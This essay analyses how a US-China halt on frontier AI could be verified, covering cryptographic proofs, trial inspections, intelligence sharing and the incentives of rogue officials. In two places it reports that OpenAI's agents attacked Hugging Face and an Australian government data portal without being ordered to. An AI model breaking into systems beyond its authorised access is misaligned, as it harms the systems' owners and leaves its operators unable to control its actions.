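A working channel between the US and China would be useful under a halt. If American analysts found an unexplained cluster of chips in China, they could ask about it before anyone imposed sanctions. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thought the channel's value would depend on whether the agreement defined an "incident" and who would be at each end. So far, the examples people give of incidents are things like stolen models and hacking.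 A suspected treaty breach is harder to discuss, because the person answering may have been told to lie.

### A pact without trust

Shlomit Wagman formerly ran Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, and investigators in that field know they miss a great deal. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She would settle for making cheating detectable enough, and its consequences severe enough, that compliance becomes the rational choice, which is the compliance condition in words.

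Wagman proposes that the two countries negotiate when to brake instead of how fast to go. They would agree on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research done by AI, and on which work would slow or stop when the signs appeared. This asks less of governments than an immediate halt, because they give up nothing until the danger is closer. However, inspectors would have to find out whether a country had reached a warning sign as well as whether it had then slowed or stopped the agreed work. An unusual jump in computing power, another of her signs, might show up in chip and electricity records, but the share of research done by AI is known only inside the laboratory, and a government that didn't want to brake could under-report it.

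Muhammad Amir, a researcher at Deakin University in Australia, argues the opposite in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs. He writes that a pause needs each side to give up an advantage on faith and "fails the moment one suspects defection". He thinks inspectors can't examine a model the way they can examine a centrifuge plant, because data, algorithms, chips and talent are spread across the world economy.

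Amir's view that a halt would be fragile is too strong as a general claim. In Aarne and Petrie's example, when detection was faster, a state could sensibly comply even if it thought its rival slightly more likely to cheat than not. When detection was slower, the state had to be far more confident that its rival would comply, and a halt like that would be nearly as fragile as Amir says. His evidence that limits don't work is that China's chip industry got round American export controls, but those are a different kind of limit because China never agreed to them.

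The Center for American Progress thinks that talks can start without trust if both governments see how much they could lose. It suggests that the Chinese Communist Party probably fears a reckless American laboratory more than its own companies, so Beijing should want to know what American laboratories are doing. That fear might bring China into talks and might even persuade it to comply, but it doesn't make China's compliance any easier to verify.

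Most experts quoted on the summits expected little. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Samm Sacks told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be near impossible, but that the presidents could allow for progress by acknowledging the risks to both countries. Amodei himself expected a joint speed limit to be very difficult.

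These forecasts are about whether governments will sign, so they are limited evidence of whether governments would cheat. There seems to be no published survey of officials in either country on how likely a covert AI project would be to escape notice. The AI Futures Project's estimates, described earlier, come closest, but they concern how a covert project would actually fare, not what officials expect, and they come from people who support a deal. It would be more useful to ask former intelligence officials in both countries for their own estimate and for what they think their counterparts would say. The gap between the answers would show which row of the table above applies to the two countries.

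### A joint paper on verification

Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Safe AI Forum, which organises dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by twelve researchers from both sides (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper draws on past cooperation to examine what China and the United States could verify together and where the limits are. The researchers think verification could let the two countries work together on more risks, because each would be more confident that the other was keeping its commitments.

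Governments and experts start by turning goals into concrete claims that somebody can check. Inspectors can't check a promise to develop AI responsibly, but if a government claims that a particular data centre ran no training job above 10²⁴ FLOP last month, they can at least compare that claim with the centre's records and power use.

Shih and colleagues describe three complementary ways of checking such claims, which they call oversight, proof and infrastructure. Judging by the names, oversight would be people who inspect and audit, proof would be technical evidence that an outsider can test, and infrastructure would be monitoring built into chips or data centres. Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggests two forms the technical evidence could take (Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*). Developers could keep tamper-evident records of which model ran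 and what it did, and they could use cryptography to prove to an outside party that something happened without revealing the model or its data. An article in Lawfare makes the same case from the American side, describing a method in which one country runs agreed code on its private data and the other can be certain that the result is genuine while seeing nothing else.

This would ease the problem that Coe and Vaynman identified, since inspectors who learn only whether a claim is true can't pass on much of military value. But while cryptography can show that a computation happened as described, it can't rule out a covert project, because records from declared data centres can't prove that there are no others.

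Shih and colleagues don't claim that any scheme is ready. The methods differ in maturity, and the group expects that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing, and contact with officials and companies. Their views are closer to those of Harack and colleagues than to David Sacks's, but unlike Harack's group, theirs includes Chinese researchers. These researchers don't speak for Beijing, but their involvement makes it a little harder to dismiss verification as an American scheme for spying on China.

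The Institute for Progress (2026), an American think tank, wants Washington to use the official dialogue for this kind of preparation. The two governments would draft joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI and prepare verification measures in case they needed them. They could start even if neither trusted the other to keep a halt.

### Why governments keep evidence to themselves

A government that can detect cheating still has to tell others about it. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue that states often want to expose violators of international rules but hold back intelligence because publishing it may reveal how they got it. The violator can then move the equipment, change its codes or look for the spy.

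Carnegie and Carson propose an international body that can receive secret evidence, act on it and keep it secret. Using data on intelligence given to the International Atomic Energy Agency, they found that states shared more after the agency got better at protecting it, and that there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities afterwards. They acknowledge that governments that supply intelligence gain influence over what the agency investigates, and that everyone else has to accept part of the case on trust.

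Sharing intelligence with the agency that ran the halt would work better against a third country than between the United States and China. If American spies found a covert project in Kazakhstan, for example, they could give the evidence to a small, well-guarded office in the agency. They would be very unlikely to do so if the project were in China, because Chinese officials would sit on the agency's council. The office could exclude American and Chinese nationals from cases about either country, but each government would then have to trust other foreigners with its best secrets, and both would be hard to persuade.

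The dilemma is harder for deterrence than for accusation. An agency that accuses a violator already has evidence and can weigh the value of using it against the source it would lose. To deter a violation, the agency has to show what it can detect before anyone has cheated.

Whether an agency gains by revealing a secret detection method depends on how well the method works once the other side knows about it. For example, an agency might have a secret method that would find 70 per cent of Chinese covert projects, while China believes the figure is 30 per cent. China then cheats, and the agency probably catches it. If the agency reveals the method, China will learn to partly evade it. If the method still finds 55 per cent of projects, China expects to be caught more often than not and complies, so the agency gains even though its method has become less effective. But if the method now finds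 only 40 per cent, China still cheats and the agency catches it less often.

By that standard, governments can be open about counting components in chip factories, rerunning a random sample of a data centre's work, or paying whistleblowers. A cheat who knows about random sampling still can't tell which jobs the inspectors will pick. An agent in a ministry or a hidden flaw in a network becomes useless once the other side learns of it, so these are better kept secret. Secret methods would still raise the actual chance of detection, and China would know that it hadn't been shown every method.

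### Showing that detection works

Governments can also demonstrate results without explaining methods. Nuclear testing provides a precedent. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured an explosion at each other's test sites to compare ways of estimating its size. A 1974 treaty limiting underground tests had gone unratified for years, partly because the two governments disagreed about how to verify compliance. They agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty came into force that December. Relations had improved for many other reasons by then, so the experiment alone doesn't explain the agreement.

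The equivalent for AI might be a game of hide-and-seek. Each country would set up mock clusters that drew as much power as real ones, and the other would name their suspected locations without having to say how it knew. If American agencies found 14 out of 20, China would have reason to estimate their success rate at about 70 per cent, although with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48 to 85 per cent.

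The scores would also be hard to interpret. Searchers would keep their best methods out of the test, and hiders would save their best disguises for a real project. A mock cluster also has no large staff who might talk, so the game would mostly test detection through satellites and power data. Even so, a state that had hidden its clusters carefully and watched a rival find most of them would probably reconsider its chances of hiding a real project.

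Trial inspections at declared data centres look more practical. The owner could plant some forbidden jobs among its customers' work and see whether foreign inspectors found them. The state that might cheat would then measure the inspectors' success itself. China might dismiss an American claim about how well sampling works as propaganda, but it would find it harder to dismiss inspectors finding a job that its own engineers had disguised.

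A dishonest state could use the same trials to learn which disguises worked. Inspectors could make this harder by limiting the number of trials and reporting only how many planted jobs they found. But this would also make the demonstration less convincing, particularly to a government that suspects the inspectors got lucky.

The most modest option is for each side to share what it has learned about dangerous models. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends limited exchanges on emerging threats and on ways of testing models for dangerous abilities. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, quoted by the Center for American Progress, thinks the United States could influence China by honestly showing what it has observed, starting with the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The Center wants American officials to brief their Chinese counterparts on the attack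 and take questions.

Such a briefing might make later American warnings more believable, because a government that admits an embarrassing failure of its own seems less likely to invent one abroad. It would also give China a better idea of the danger, which makes the halt worth more to both countries. But it wouldn't prove that America could find a secret Chinese data centre.

### Violators who are too sure of themselves

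All these demonstrations depend on the other government drawing the right conclusion, which it might not do. North Korea was apparently surprised by what inspectors could learn from specks of plutonium, which shows that a violator can prepare for one kind of detection and overlook another. People deciding whether to commit crimes also often misjudge the risk.

A government that compares several secret plans will also tend to underestimate the risk of the one it chooses. Suppose its planners propose five covert projects, each with a true 60 per cent chance of discovery. They estimate each chance separately and may be wrong by up to 20 percentage points in either direction. The government prefers the plan that looks safest, which is the one whose risk the planners have underestimated most. On average, that plan will seem to have a 47 per cent chance of discovery. If the government accepts only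 risks below 50 per cent, it will often go ahead, even though every plan is too risky and the planners weren't biased.

The real chance of discovery therefore needs to exceed the threshold by enough to allow for the planners' errors. If it were 70 per cent, errors of the same size couldn't take any estimate below 50, and the government would reject all five plans. A demonstration that narrows the planners' errors to 10 points would have the same effect with the real chance left at 60 per cent. So money spent on convincing the other side may deter as much as money spent on finding more of its projects, and may well cost less.

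### Officials who cheat on their own leaders

Convincing a president that cheating would be detected doesn't deter a general or a company acting without his knowledge. An official who hides a project may not expect to suffer if foreigners find it, as the Soviet cases showed, or may assume that the state will protect him once he has produced something valuable.

*Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail in China, argues that Chinese regulators can lack the power or the incentive to uphold national law consistently, let alone an international treaty. It offers civil nuclear power as a more hopeful precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Chinese facilities alongside two Chinese bodies, which aren't independent of the Communist Party but have still provided a working system of technical checks.

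Foreign inspectors could help a leader who wanted to keep a halt. They would give a Chinese president a second way of learning what his own army was doing, and an American president a second way of learning what a company like OpenAI was doing. OpenAI has had trouble keeping track of its own systems. Its agents have hacked into outside websites, including an Australian government data portal, without anybody ordering them to. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche asked how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that such an incident wasn't a deliberate attack. Under a halt, they would face the same question about a secret training run.

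A leader who discovers and shuts down a rogue project can either report it or keep quiet. Suppose the halt is worth 6 to him and punishment for a violation would reduce that to 2, a loss of 4. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the other side later learns of the project, keeping quiet is worth 4.8 on average, so he will report it only if the penalty for doing so is less than 1.2. If the chance is 80 per cent, keeping quiet is worth 2.8, and he will accept a penalty of up to 3.2. Good detection would therefore let the parties impose a larger penalty on a government that confessed, but it would still have to be smaller than the penalty for one that waited for inspectors to find the project.
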